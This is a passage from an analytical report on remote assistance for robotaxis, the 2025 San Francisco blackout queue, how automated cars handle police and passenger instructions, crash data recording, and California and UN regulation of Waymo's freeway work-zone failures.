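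Markey's staff object that distance slows communication and that the agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences. McNamara replied that the network route matters more than distance, since Waymo's two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Working from the Philippines adds 100 ms, which is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to study a scene. The objection about licences is stronger, because road rules differ between countries and an agent may have to interpret a sign or signal. However, Waymo trains its overseas agents in the road rules that apply where its cars drive, and the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, not overseas.

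None of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles get help. Waymo and May Mobility said that figure was confidential, as were their internal policies and any crashes that assistance had contributed to. Tesla didn't answer those questions or the one about delays. Motional reported no crashes or near-misses caused by assistance. It also said that unusual stationary obstacles now account for about 6 per cent of its remote interactions, down from about 90 per cent in 2022. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show whether its cars need help less often.

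Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the companies are hiding how limited their systems are, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. McNamara argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about the ADS, because the ADS resolves most of them alone. That is a fair point about requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

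Waymo's other figures do show that people can be involved in only a small part of the driving, although it may well be the hardest part. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drive more than 4 million miles. That is at most one hour of assistance for every 340 miles, even if the agents are never idle. At an average of 15 mph, a car takes nearly 23 hours to drive 340 miles.

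### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

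The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

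Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Remote staff may have had to move certain cars first to free the others, which is difficult when they deal with each car separately. For example, an agent might tell a car to go when another stationary Waymo is directly in front of it.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

Waiting ten seconds for confirmation at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for a single car. To see why the same rule fails for a fleet, suppose there are *N* cars and *c* assistants. Each car drives for *T* minutes on average between requests, then waits *W* minutes from sending a request to getting the answer. Each assistant takes *s* minutes to deal with a request.

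When every assistant is busy, they answer *c*/*s* requests a minute. Each car sends one request every *T* + *W* minutes, so the fleet sends *N*/(*T* + *W*) a minute. The queue settles at the length where these two rates are equal, which gives:

W = Ns/c − T

If the result is less than *s*, the assistants can keep up and a car waits only as long as its own request takes. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cars and 25 assistants who each take half a minute per request. It assumes that every car stops until it gets an answer.

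| Driving time between requests | Assistants busy | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 33% | 0.5 min | 8 |
| 30 min | 66% | 0.5 min | 16 |
| 15 min | 100% | 5 min | 250 |
| 10 min | 100% | 10 min | 500 |
| 5 min | 100% | 15 min | 750 |

The wait doesn't change when the time between requests falls from 60 minutes to 30, but at 15 minutes the wait is ten times as long and 250 cars are standing still. The company would have little warning, because the service works normally until the assistants run out of spare time. In reality, queues would start to form a little earlier because requests arrive unevenly.

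A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. A power cut gives them all the same problem at once. The stationary cars then block junctions and create confusing situations that the cars behind may also need help with.

Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive. With requests every five minutes, this fleet would need about 91 assistants to avoid a queue, and on an ordinary day fewer than one in ten of them would be busy. Doubling the staff to 50 would still leave each car waiting five minutes. Reducing how often the cars need help would be far more effective. If they drove for 30 minutes between requests, the original 25 assistants could cope.

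Waymo chose that approach. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the blackout, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. One message can now replace thousands of separate answers, but a mistake in it could affect thousands of cars, whereas the wrong answer in Austin went to only one. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions in December, so a car that has received outage information still has to check whether someone is directing traffic.

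Tesla cited the blackout to criticise Waymo in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. According to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, Tesla said the blackout raised "important questions" about reliability and that US-based support staff deal with problems more reliably. The location of the staff would have made little difference to the queue unless American staff answer much faster. Tesla also told the commission that its service relies on drivers in the cars as well as remote operators. A driver in the car can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without asking a remote operator.

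### Rules for remote staff

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow autonomous vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle but doesn't have to watch it constantly. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose the manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out.

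German law requires the supervisor to approve such manoeuvres, so a German operator could not clear a backlog of them as Waymo did, by letting the cars decide more on their own. It would have to add supervisors or take cars off the road. The duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres has the same weakness as the American companies' checks, because a car can refuse only what it recognises as dangerous.

Under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, a remote intervention operator may confirm a manoeuvre but must not drive. Most of what the seven companies describe would also fit this role. Tesla's direct control would not, and Waymo's 2 mph prompt would be debatable.

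California allows both remote assistance and remote driving under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. According to the Assembly's paper, a remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, while a remote assistant gives information or advice or sets the vehicle a new goal. Companies must train both groups, and both must be able to immobilise a vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop. A company that uses remote drivers must also tell the DMV when they may drive and how it assigns them.

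Remote staff in California need a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, so Waymo can keep using its agents in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of cars have no such limit, although the state limits taxi drivers' hours.

The blackout influenced the public debate on these rules, but the rules would only partly prevent a repeat. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That deals with the 53-minute hold, but it doesn't oblige a company to answer its own cars quickly, and the Assembly's paper mentions no minimum number of assistants. The California DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and in the queue calculation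 halving the fleet helps as much as doubling the staff.

California's new reporting rules also have a gap. Companies must report an "immobilisation", in which a vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. The Assembly's paper gives the blackout as an example. But a car that waits ten minutes for an assistant's answer and then drives away by itself doesn't seem to meet this definition, so the DMV might never receive a report of the kind of delay that blocked San Francisco's streets.

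The United States has no federal standard for remote staff, and Markey (2026) has urged NHTSA to investigate how the companies use them. The UN working group postponed addressing remote assistance when it wrote Regulation 185 and GTR 26. Until common rules exist, the same car may need a supervisor's approval to cross a solid line in Hamburg but only an assistant's advice in San Francisco.

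## When police, road workers or passengers give the vehicle instructions

A vehicle can check that a remote assistant's advice came over the company's own secure connection. A police officer at a junction doesn't use that connection, so the vehicle must rely on its cameras and microphones to identify the officer and interpret the instructions, often within a few seconds. Passengers are easier to identify, but they may ask for things that would be dangerous to do immediately.

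### Why an officer's signal comes first

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic gives instructions from authorised officials priority over signs, lights, road markings and other traffic rules, because these suit ordinary conditions. A traffic light will stay green even if a lorry is burning on the road ahead, and an officer can direct traffic there only if every driver follows the officer's signals instead of the light. The United States is not a party to the convention, but its states have similar laws. In California, for example, it is an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a uniformed peace officer.

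This priority has limits. Under the convention, an officer's raised arm means "stop", except to drivers who can no longer stop safely. When an officer waves a car through a red light, the driver must still look out for pedestrians. In the kind of rulebook that Censi and colleagues proposed, the officer's signal would rank above the rule about red lights but below the rule against hitting people.

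### What the vehicle has to work out

A police officer in a junction may raise a palm to stop a car that has a green light. The car first has to notice the officer, who may be standing among pedestrians or behind a van. Some instructions come without a visible person. Road workers usually close a lane with cones and signs, and Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that a recall filing in June described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones.

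The car then has to determine whether the person has authority. California's law makes the duty to obey depend on a uniform, but uniforms differ between towns, and a road worker's high-visibility jacket looks much like a cyclist's. Real officers are also rare among the people who gesture at cars. Suppose 1,000 people gesture at a fleet's cars and 20 of them have authority. If the software recognises 19 of the 20 and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the other 980 (about 20 people), it classifies 98 per cent of the people correctly, but about half of those it accepts have no authority.

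Even a genuine signal can be hard to interpret. An officer's raised palm may be meant for the next lane, or a firefighter further on may be waving the same car forward. Signals also vary between countries, and a proposed change to the UN's draft guidance, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would add this variation to the guidance's examples.

Finally, the car needs a safe way to comply. In April 2022, police in San Francisco stopped a driverless Cruise car that had its headlights off at night. As an officer walked away, the car drove off and stopped again further along the road. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place. That may have been sensible, but to the officers it must have looked like a driver trying to escape. A later stop seems to have gone more smoothly. *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) describes how officers looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California,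 pulled over an empty Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

### Why stopping needs less proof than going

The car can't be certain that the person giving an instruction has authority, so the formula for driver overrides applies here too. The car should obey if the probability that the person has authority is greater than *W* / (*W* + *R*), where *W* is now the harm from obeying someone without authority and *R* is the harm from ignoring someone who has it.

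Suppose that stopping for the wrong person does 1 unit of harm, because the car only loses some time, and that ignoring a real officer's instruction to stop does 20. The car should then stop if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the person is an officer. For an instruction to drive through a red light, the harms are roughly reversed, so the car should obey only if the chance is more than about 95 per cent. The imaginary software above, which is right about only half of the people it accepts, would be good enough for stopping but far too unreliable for running red lights.

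Stopping can also be the more harmful mistake. If a firefighter is waving a car out of the path of a fire engine, a car that waits for more proof blocks the engine. Ignoring a real instruction then does much more harm than a short delay, so the car should need less evidence before it moves, provided the way ahead is clear.

### Cars at fires and police operations

In January 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco drove into an area where firefighters were working and approached their hoses. According to the city's transport officials, the firefighters could not stop it until they broke one of its front windows. By August, the fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. The figure is useful because it comes from a public body, but it covers everything from brief delays to serious obstruction. Calculating a failure rate would also require the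 number of emergencies that robotaxis passed without trouble.

Police scenes can be dangerous for passengers. In December 2025, a Waymo drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A human driver would probably have stayed away on seeing the drawn guns, even if nobody had closed the road.

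### The UN clause on road safety agents

Paragraph 6.1.2.11 of Regulation 185 covers instructions from "road safety agents", such as police officers, firefighters and road workers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the British draft guidance of April 2026, the ADS must have strategies to detect these instructions and respond to them. Examples include instructions to pull over, give way, move out of the way, avoid a particular road and not overtake. An agent might give them through lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or the message board on a patrol car's roof. The summary doesn't mention hand signals, although officers often rely on them at junctions.

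The draft gives manufacturers several ways to comply. If the vehicle has a fallback user, it can hand control to that person. A manufacturer can also rely on remote intervention or let the road safety agent drive.

A handover is reasonable when a siren behind the car means "pull over", but it is too slow when someone raises a palm to stop the car. At 30 mph, a car travels about 134 m in the ten seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows for a takeover. Countries have disagreed about whether a fallback user must listen for sirens. The Scottish Law Commission considered the French and Australian approaches to emergency vehicles and concluded that the user should not have to respond to anything without a transition demand. On that view, the ADS must detect the siren and then issue the demand.

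Remote intervention has been more contentious. The British draft made the ADS responsible for detecting instructions but let someone else respond to them. A change request on GlobalAutoRegs would make the ADS responsible for both and delete the examples of remote intervention, because the UN group is due to discuss that topic in its next phase. A person viewing a camera image can probably interpret an unfamiliar gesture better than the software, so the stricter wording could discourage useful help. But it would stop a manufacturer from relying on a remote assistant who may be busy, as many were during the San Francisco blackout.

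A later proposal, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would allow the ADS to be switched off so that someone else can follow the instruction. This would work in a car with a steering wheel, which a police officer could drive to the kerb, but not in a Zoox or a Cybercab, which have no manual driving controls.

### California's duties towards emergency responders

California's rules focus on what the company must provide. Driverless taxis need a two-way voice link and the company needs a dedicated emergency phone line, according to SlashGear's *Even A Driverless Waymo Car Can Get Stopped At A DUI Checkpoint*. An officer beside the car can therefore speak to a person at the company. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* says the emergency provisions take effect on 1 July 2026.

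If talking doesn't help, the officer may need to move the vehicle. Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations* reports that vehicles must have a manual override that first responders can reach. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that companies must also write a plan telling responders how to deal with the vehicle and get it off the road, and must support responders' training. The training matters because a firefighter who meets several companies' vehicles may have to remember a different procedure for each.

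In California, local emergency officials can also electronically order the company to keep its vehicles out of an area temporarily. The state's DMV calls these "do not enter" orders. The underlying law, Assembly Bill 1777, gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

| What responders need | UN Regulation 185 and its draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|
| To reach someone at the company | One draft allows remote intervention; a change request would remove it from the examples | Two-way voice link; calls answered within 30 seconds |
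| To move the vehicle themselves | The manufacturer may let the road safety agent drive | Manual override that responders can reach |
| To clear an area | "Avoid a specific road" is an example of an instruction to a vehicle | An electronic order to the company covers its fleet |

An order to the whole fleet works well for a large fire that will burn for hours, because firefighters don't have to turn cars away one by one and the cars don't have to recognise a fire hose. It is less useful in the first minutes of an emergency, when officials may not yet know which streets to close.

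The United States has no equivalent federal rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders and work zones, and is taking comments on the topics until 31 July 2027.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) was clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280 near San Francisco. Its officers used a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic and hold it behind them until the road is clear. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a passenger's video in which a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and one of the patrol cars swerved into the gap. The CHP confirmed that several officers had used their cars to block the Waymo, which then stayed behind them with the rest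 of the traffic.

Waymo had not explained the car's behaviour when these reports appeared. The hesitation suggests that the car had detected the patrol cars, so it most likely failed to recognise that the officers were using their cars' position and speed to give an instruction. A planner that treats the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles may use a gap beside them to overtake. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar point in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He thinks automated vehicles are safer than human drivers and can identify everything on the road, but that they often "can't understand context".

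California's new tools would not have helped much. If an officer had called Waymo and the company had taken the full 30 seconds to answer, a car moving at 20 mph would have travelled about 270 m by then. Nobody could have reached a manual override in a moving car, and an order to avoid the area might have taken two minutes to reach the fleet. According to Police1, the CHP did not contact Waymo.

The car's ordinary collision avoidance probably stopped it by treating the patrol car as an obstacle. It is reassuring that the car yielded once its path was blocked, but the officers had to put their vehicles in its way, and the debris crew ahead depended on them succeeding. Five days later, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing this incident and entries into construction zones.

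### What passengers can ask for

A robotaxi passenger can usually press a "pull over" button on a screen or in the app, call a support agent, or open the door once the car has stopped. EU rules for fully automated vehicles require that occupants be able to request a stop and get out of a stationary vehicle.

Operators treat the passenger's stop button as a request to find a safe place to stop. A car at 60 mph, a mile from the next exit, needs about a minute to get there. It could stop in its lane within seconds, but that would leave the passenger in the path of fast traffic. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the screen in front of the employee riding in the car had separate buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. Having two buttons lets a trained person choose how urgent the stop is, but a frightened passenger might press the wrong one.

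If the passenger has only a single stop button, the car cannot distinguish someone who feels sick from someone who smells smoke, and only the smoke could justify stopping in a live lane. A support agent can ask what is wrong and call an ambulance if necessary. The screen can also confirm that the car has received the request and is looking for somewhere to stop, so that the passenger doesn't mistake the delay for a refusal and try to climb out.

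These channels don't always work quickly. Around the end of 2024, a passenger called Mike Johns filmed himself on his way to the airport in a Waymo that kept circling a car park in Arizona. He was talking to a support agent, who could not immediately stop the car.

Passengers may also face a situation where no choice looks safe. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May 2026 he and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove into a construction zone and sped up while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. Stopping immediately might have left the couple among construction machinery, but continuing put them and the workers at risk. The car should have obeyed the signs before the passengers had any reason to intervene.

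Doors involve a similar compromise. If they stay locked, a passenger could be trapped in a burning car, but a passenger who opens one without looking could hit a cyclist. Waymo's cars warn passengers about approaching cyclists and pedestrians. A warning leaves passengers free to get out, so it can reduce the risk of a collision but not eliminate it. In 2025, the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued the company after a passenger opened a door into her path in San Francisco. She alleged that the warning system had failed.

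### When anyone can stop the car

A car that stops for anyone who might be an officer will also stop for people who have no right to stop it. Usually this delays the car by a few seconds, but in the autumn of 2024, two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman riding alone inside. The Waymo stayed where it was because driving off risked hitting them, though a human driver might have found a way to leave.

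Someone could also impersonate an official to send a car the wrong way. Requiring strong evidence before the car breaks a traffic rule gives some protection, and a remote assistant can look at doubtful cases, but a convincing impersonator could fool both the car and the assistant. If every firefighter can use a manual override without special equipment, a thief may be able to use it as well. Requiring a key or code would make this harder, but the first firefighter to arrive may not have one.

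Cautious cars may also change how people behave around them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) modelled crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted or aggressive. If they know an automated car will always yield, they can step out at any time. Millard-Ball thought this could make city streets better for walking but slow the cars so much that fewer people would want to use them. He analysed incentives and did not measure how often pedestrians do this. Waymo's more assertive driving might weaken the incentive, but only while pedestrians believe the car might not yield.

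The evidence on how often people deliberately obstruct the cars is mostly anecdotal. The Los Angeles Times mentions Santa Monica residents who did so to protest against two charging stations, but gives no count. Official reports may not provide one either, because California's definition of an immobilisation seems to leave out cars that later drive away by themselves. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week. If people blocked ten of its cars a day, that would affect about one trip in 7,000, which would barely change the company's overall performance figures but could still frighten the passengers.

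Making automated cars easier to recognise could help the police, but it could also help people who want to obstruct the cars. In October 2026, Japan proposed requirements for a marker lamp at the front and rear that would stay lit while the ADS is driving, partly to help with traffic management and enforcement. An officer who saw the lamp would know not to expect a nod from the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, about 70 per cent of people surveyed in Japan, the UK, the United States and Germany wanted an outward sign of whether a car was driving itself. But the lamp would also show pedestrians which cars are most likely to yield.

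## How a vehicle's decision is challenged afterwards

The officers on Interstate 280 kept one Waymo behind them, but only the company could change how the rest of its fleet would respond to the next traffic break. A regulator, a court or an injured person who wants a company to change its software first needs evidence of what the car did, and the company usually holds most of that evidence.

### What the vehicle records

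Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 lane-keeping system must log the time of certain events, including when it is switched on or off, issues a transition demand, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The log also records whether the driver overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating, and when the system weakened or suppressed the driver's input. It can therefore show whether the driver or the system was driving and whether either overrode the other, but not what was on the road.

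The UN rules of 2026 add images to the recorded data. An amendment of 10 June, two weeks before the vote, proposed requiring vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In Tempe, that window would have covered all 5.6 seconds in which Uber's sensors tracked the woman. It is less useful for a failed takeover. If a car crashes ten seconds after a transition demand and the crash triggers the recording, the images start three seconds after the demand. Investigators would know when the car issued the demand but could not see the road at that moment.

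Dangerous driving does not always end in a crash. Nobody was hurt when the Waymo passed the school bus in Austin, and a recorder triggered only by a collision would have saved no images. Robotaxi companies keep much more data than the rules require and can search it for such cases, but outsiders can't search that data.

### Who can obtain the records

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to get the data, though federal investigators have their own access. The law protects private owners' data from insurers, but it does little to help someone hit by a robotaxi, because the company that makes the software often also owns the car.

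An injured person can sue and ask the court to make the company hand over its records, but this takes time and the company has to find the records. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs hired an expert to recover data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find it. Claimants have a more direct route under German law, which requires the keeper of a car with a Level 3 system to arrange for people to get the recorder's data after a crash if they need it for a claim. But that data mainly shows when control passed between the driver and the system.

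The EU's Product Liability Directive could help with the harder question of whether the software was at fault. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

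Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, such as those about jobs or credit, but it does not cover a car's driving.

### What companies must report

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was active during the 30 seconds before the crash. Under a June 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. They must report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026).

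The order does not cover a car that breaks the law without hitting anything. According to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses after a media report of a single incident. A Waymo in Atlanta had driven round a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) notes that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and concludes that similar earlier incidents were very likely. One robotaxi's mistake is strong evidence about every car with the same software, much stronger than one driver's mistake is about other drivers.

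California publishes its own crash figures. By 19 November 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported that year, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo does most of the driverless driving in the state, so a large share is to be expected. The count doesn't show who caused the crashes or how often they happened per mile.

The UN rules require makers to monitor their vehicles in use and report certain occurrences to the authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as critical. If authorities set the thresholds around injuries and damage, they will miss incidents that cause neither, as NHTSA does. If they include every broken traffic rule, they may get more reports than they can read.

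### Who can order a change

| Body | Main sources of information | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Crash reports, complaints and compulsory information requests | A recall |
| NTSB | Its own investigations, with the company taking part | Nothing, though it can recommend changes |
| California DMV | Company reports and police notices | Limits on a permit, suspension or revocation |
| Type-approval authority | Audits and in-service reports | Corrections, or withdrawal of the approval |
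| Civil court | Evidence disclosed in a lawsuit | Usually compensation |

A company that fails to answer an information request from NHTSA can face a civil penalty. The NTSB depends more on cooperation. It says its Austin investigation has two parties, the school district and Waymo. Waymo therefore helps establish the facts about its own cars, but the district also has a formal role and can supply its own evidence.

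The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government issue a redress notice, which requires a company to put right the harm or inconvenience its vehicles have caused people. A compliance notice can require the company to change how it operates.

### Why a record does not give a reason

The NTSB could explain why Uber's car did not brake in Tempe because Uber's engineers had written the rules it followed. Engineers don't write such rules for an end-to-end planner, a neural network whose choices depend on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Even a perfect recording of the sensor data and the chosen path would show only what the car did and what it could have detected, not which part of the scene led it to choose that path.

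*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a network can seem to have learned the right behaviour when it hasn't. Suppose a network learns to drive from videos in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It may learn to brake when it sees the light, and never learn to look for pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps out in the recordings, the driver brakes and the light comes on, so the network brakes too and looks correct. The mistake appears only when the car has to brake by itself and the light is off.

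Engineers can investigate a vehicle's mistake by replaying the scene with one thing changed. If a car drove into a closed lane, they might run the same software 20 times on the original scene and 20 times with larger cones. If the car enters the lane 18 times with the original cones and twice with the larger ones, cone size probably matters. Usually only the company can run this test, because it requires the exact software version and the full sensor data. The test also shows only the effects of changes that someone thought to try.

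Another approach is to generate written explanations of the car's actions. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, asked people to describe what the driver did and why in more than 77 hours of driving videos. They used these descriptions to train a model to explain a learned controller's actions. The annotators had to infer the driver's reasons from the video, so a model trained on their answers may produce plausible explanations that have little to do with why the controller acted. To reduce this risk, Kim and colleagues tied the explanations to the parts of the image that influenced the controller most.

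Explanations can still help people in the car. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulator in which the car sometimes braked automatically. Drivers preferred messages that gave a reason, such as an obstacle ahead, and drove better with them than with messages that only announced the braking. Drivers who got both kinds of message drove most safely but found them annoying. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), a simulated driving study with 232 participants, found that wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, even when it drove equally well. Makers therefore have an incentive to produce explanations that convince people, which may not be the accurate ones an investigator needs.

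### Designing for dispute

Even an accurate explanation of a vehicle's decision achieves little if nobody has to respond to complaints. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how to keep AI systems open to human intervention throughout their life cycle. It proposes features such as explanations, user controls, a way to request human review and tools for outside scrutiny. It also recommends practices for developers, including monitoring after release and third-party oversight.

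In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), the same researchers applied these ideas to vehicles that photograph streets for a city government. They made a film about an imaginary camera car whose decisions residents could dispute, and discussed the film with 17 civil servants in Amsterdam. The interviews raised practical difficulties, such as how to include residents who rarely complain and whether the city had enough staff to act on what it heard.

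An automated car approaching a row of cones can't wait for a review the way a camera car's output can, so it makes more sense to challenge the general driving policy than a single manoeuvre. Road workers could challenge how a fleet treats cones, and the company could test their suggestions before the next release. The workers would need data on near misses with road crews, which companies rarely publish.

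### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The dispute over Waymo's freeway driving shows how the formal channels work. Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. The rest of the timeline consists of Waymo's later recall and the state's order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
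| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software; cars begin returning to freeways on 25 June |
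| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo wrote that in the May incidents its software had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The first fault is a badly ranked rule, which a rulebook is supposed to expose, and the second is a failure of perception. They need different remedies, but a reader of the form can't tell which mattered more, and Waymo left the separate field for the cause blank.

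The remedy addressed both faults. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be among them. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help there. But outsiders had little chance to examine the fix before the cars returned to freeways. In the first version of the form NHTSA published, dated 17 June, Waymo promised improvements only in general terms. The fuller version is dated 2 July, a week after the cars had begun returning. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, perhaps because Waymo brought the service back gradually.

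The autumn incidents came after that update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's order cites three cars that entered a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates this to 5 November, but it could be the same event as the three incidents of 9 November.

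Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the California DMV, told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents in May. He said the freeway service posed an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were in the closed lanes. The DMV will review Waymo's corrections before deciding whether to lift the restriction, according to CBS News.

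Comparing the 11 incidents with Waymo's half a million trips a week would understate the failure rate, because most of those trips never go near a closed freeway lane. A fair rate would compare the incidents with the number of closures the cars handled correctly, but the June recall report does not include that number. The absence of injuries is weak reassurance, because the outcome would have been different if a worker had been standing 20 m further along the lane.

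Waymo had no software fix ready when it filed the November recall, so its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers compares this with the company's earlier response to flooded roads. Waymo applied the restriction in every state where it operates, although California's order applies only in California. The same software would presumably have made the same mistakes in Phoenix.

### California's graduated powers

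The DMV adopted its new regulations on 28 April 2026. Before then, police who saw an empty car break a traffic law had nobody to ticket, as the officers in San Bruno found after the illegal U-turn. Since July, they have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which is not itself a fine. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, which can investigate and consider it when deciding what the company may do.

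A fine for one U-turn would be trivial for a company the size of Alphabet, but a hundred notices about the same junction could matter much more, because they would reveal a pattern that the company might not have reported. An officer has to be there to see the offence, so the notices will be most useful for common mistakes on busy streets.

The California DMV can also restrict a permit by place, speed, weather or fleet size, and it warns that it may restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars ignore an emergency "do not enter" order. After the dragging in San Francisco, Cruise lost both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to the California State Assembly. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's freeway order limits both of the same permits for Waymo. Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets and says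 it can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

A regulator can act early more easily with a limited order, because it doesn't have to shut down the whole company over one fault. But it has to choose the right limit. If Waymo's cars have trouble with cones in general, banning them from freeways still leaves road crews on city streets exposed, though cars usually pass them more slowly there.

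The DMV imposed the restriction on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. Waymo's passengers and the crews working on the freeways had an interest in knowing sooner.

### The school-bus recall

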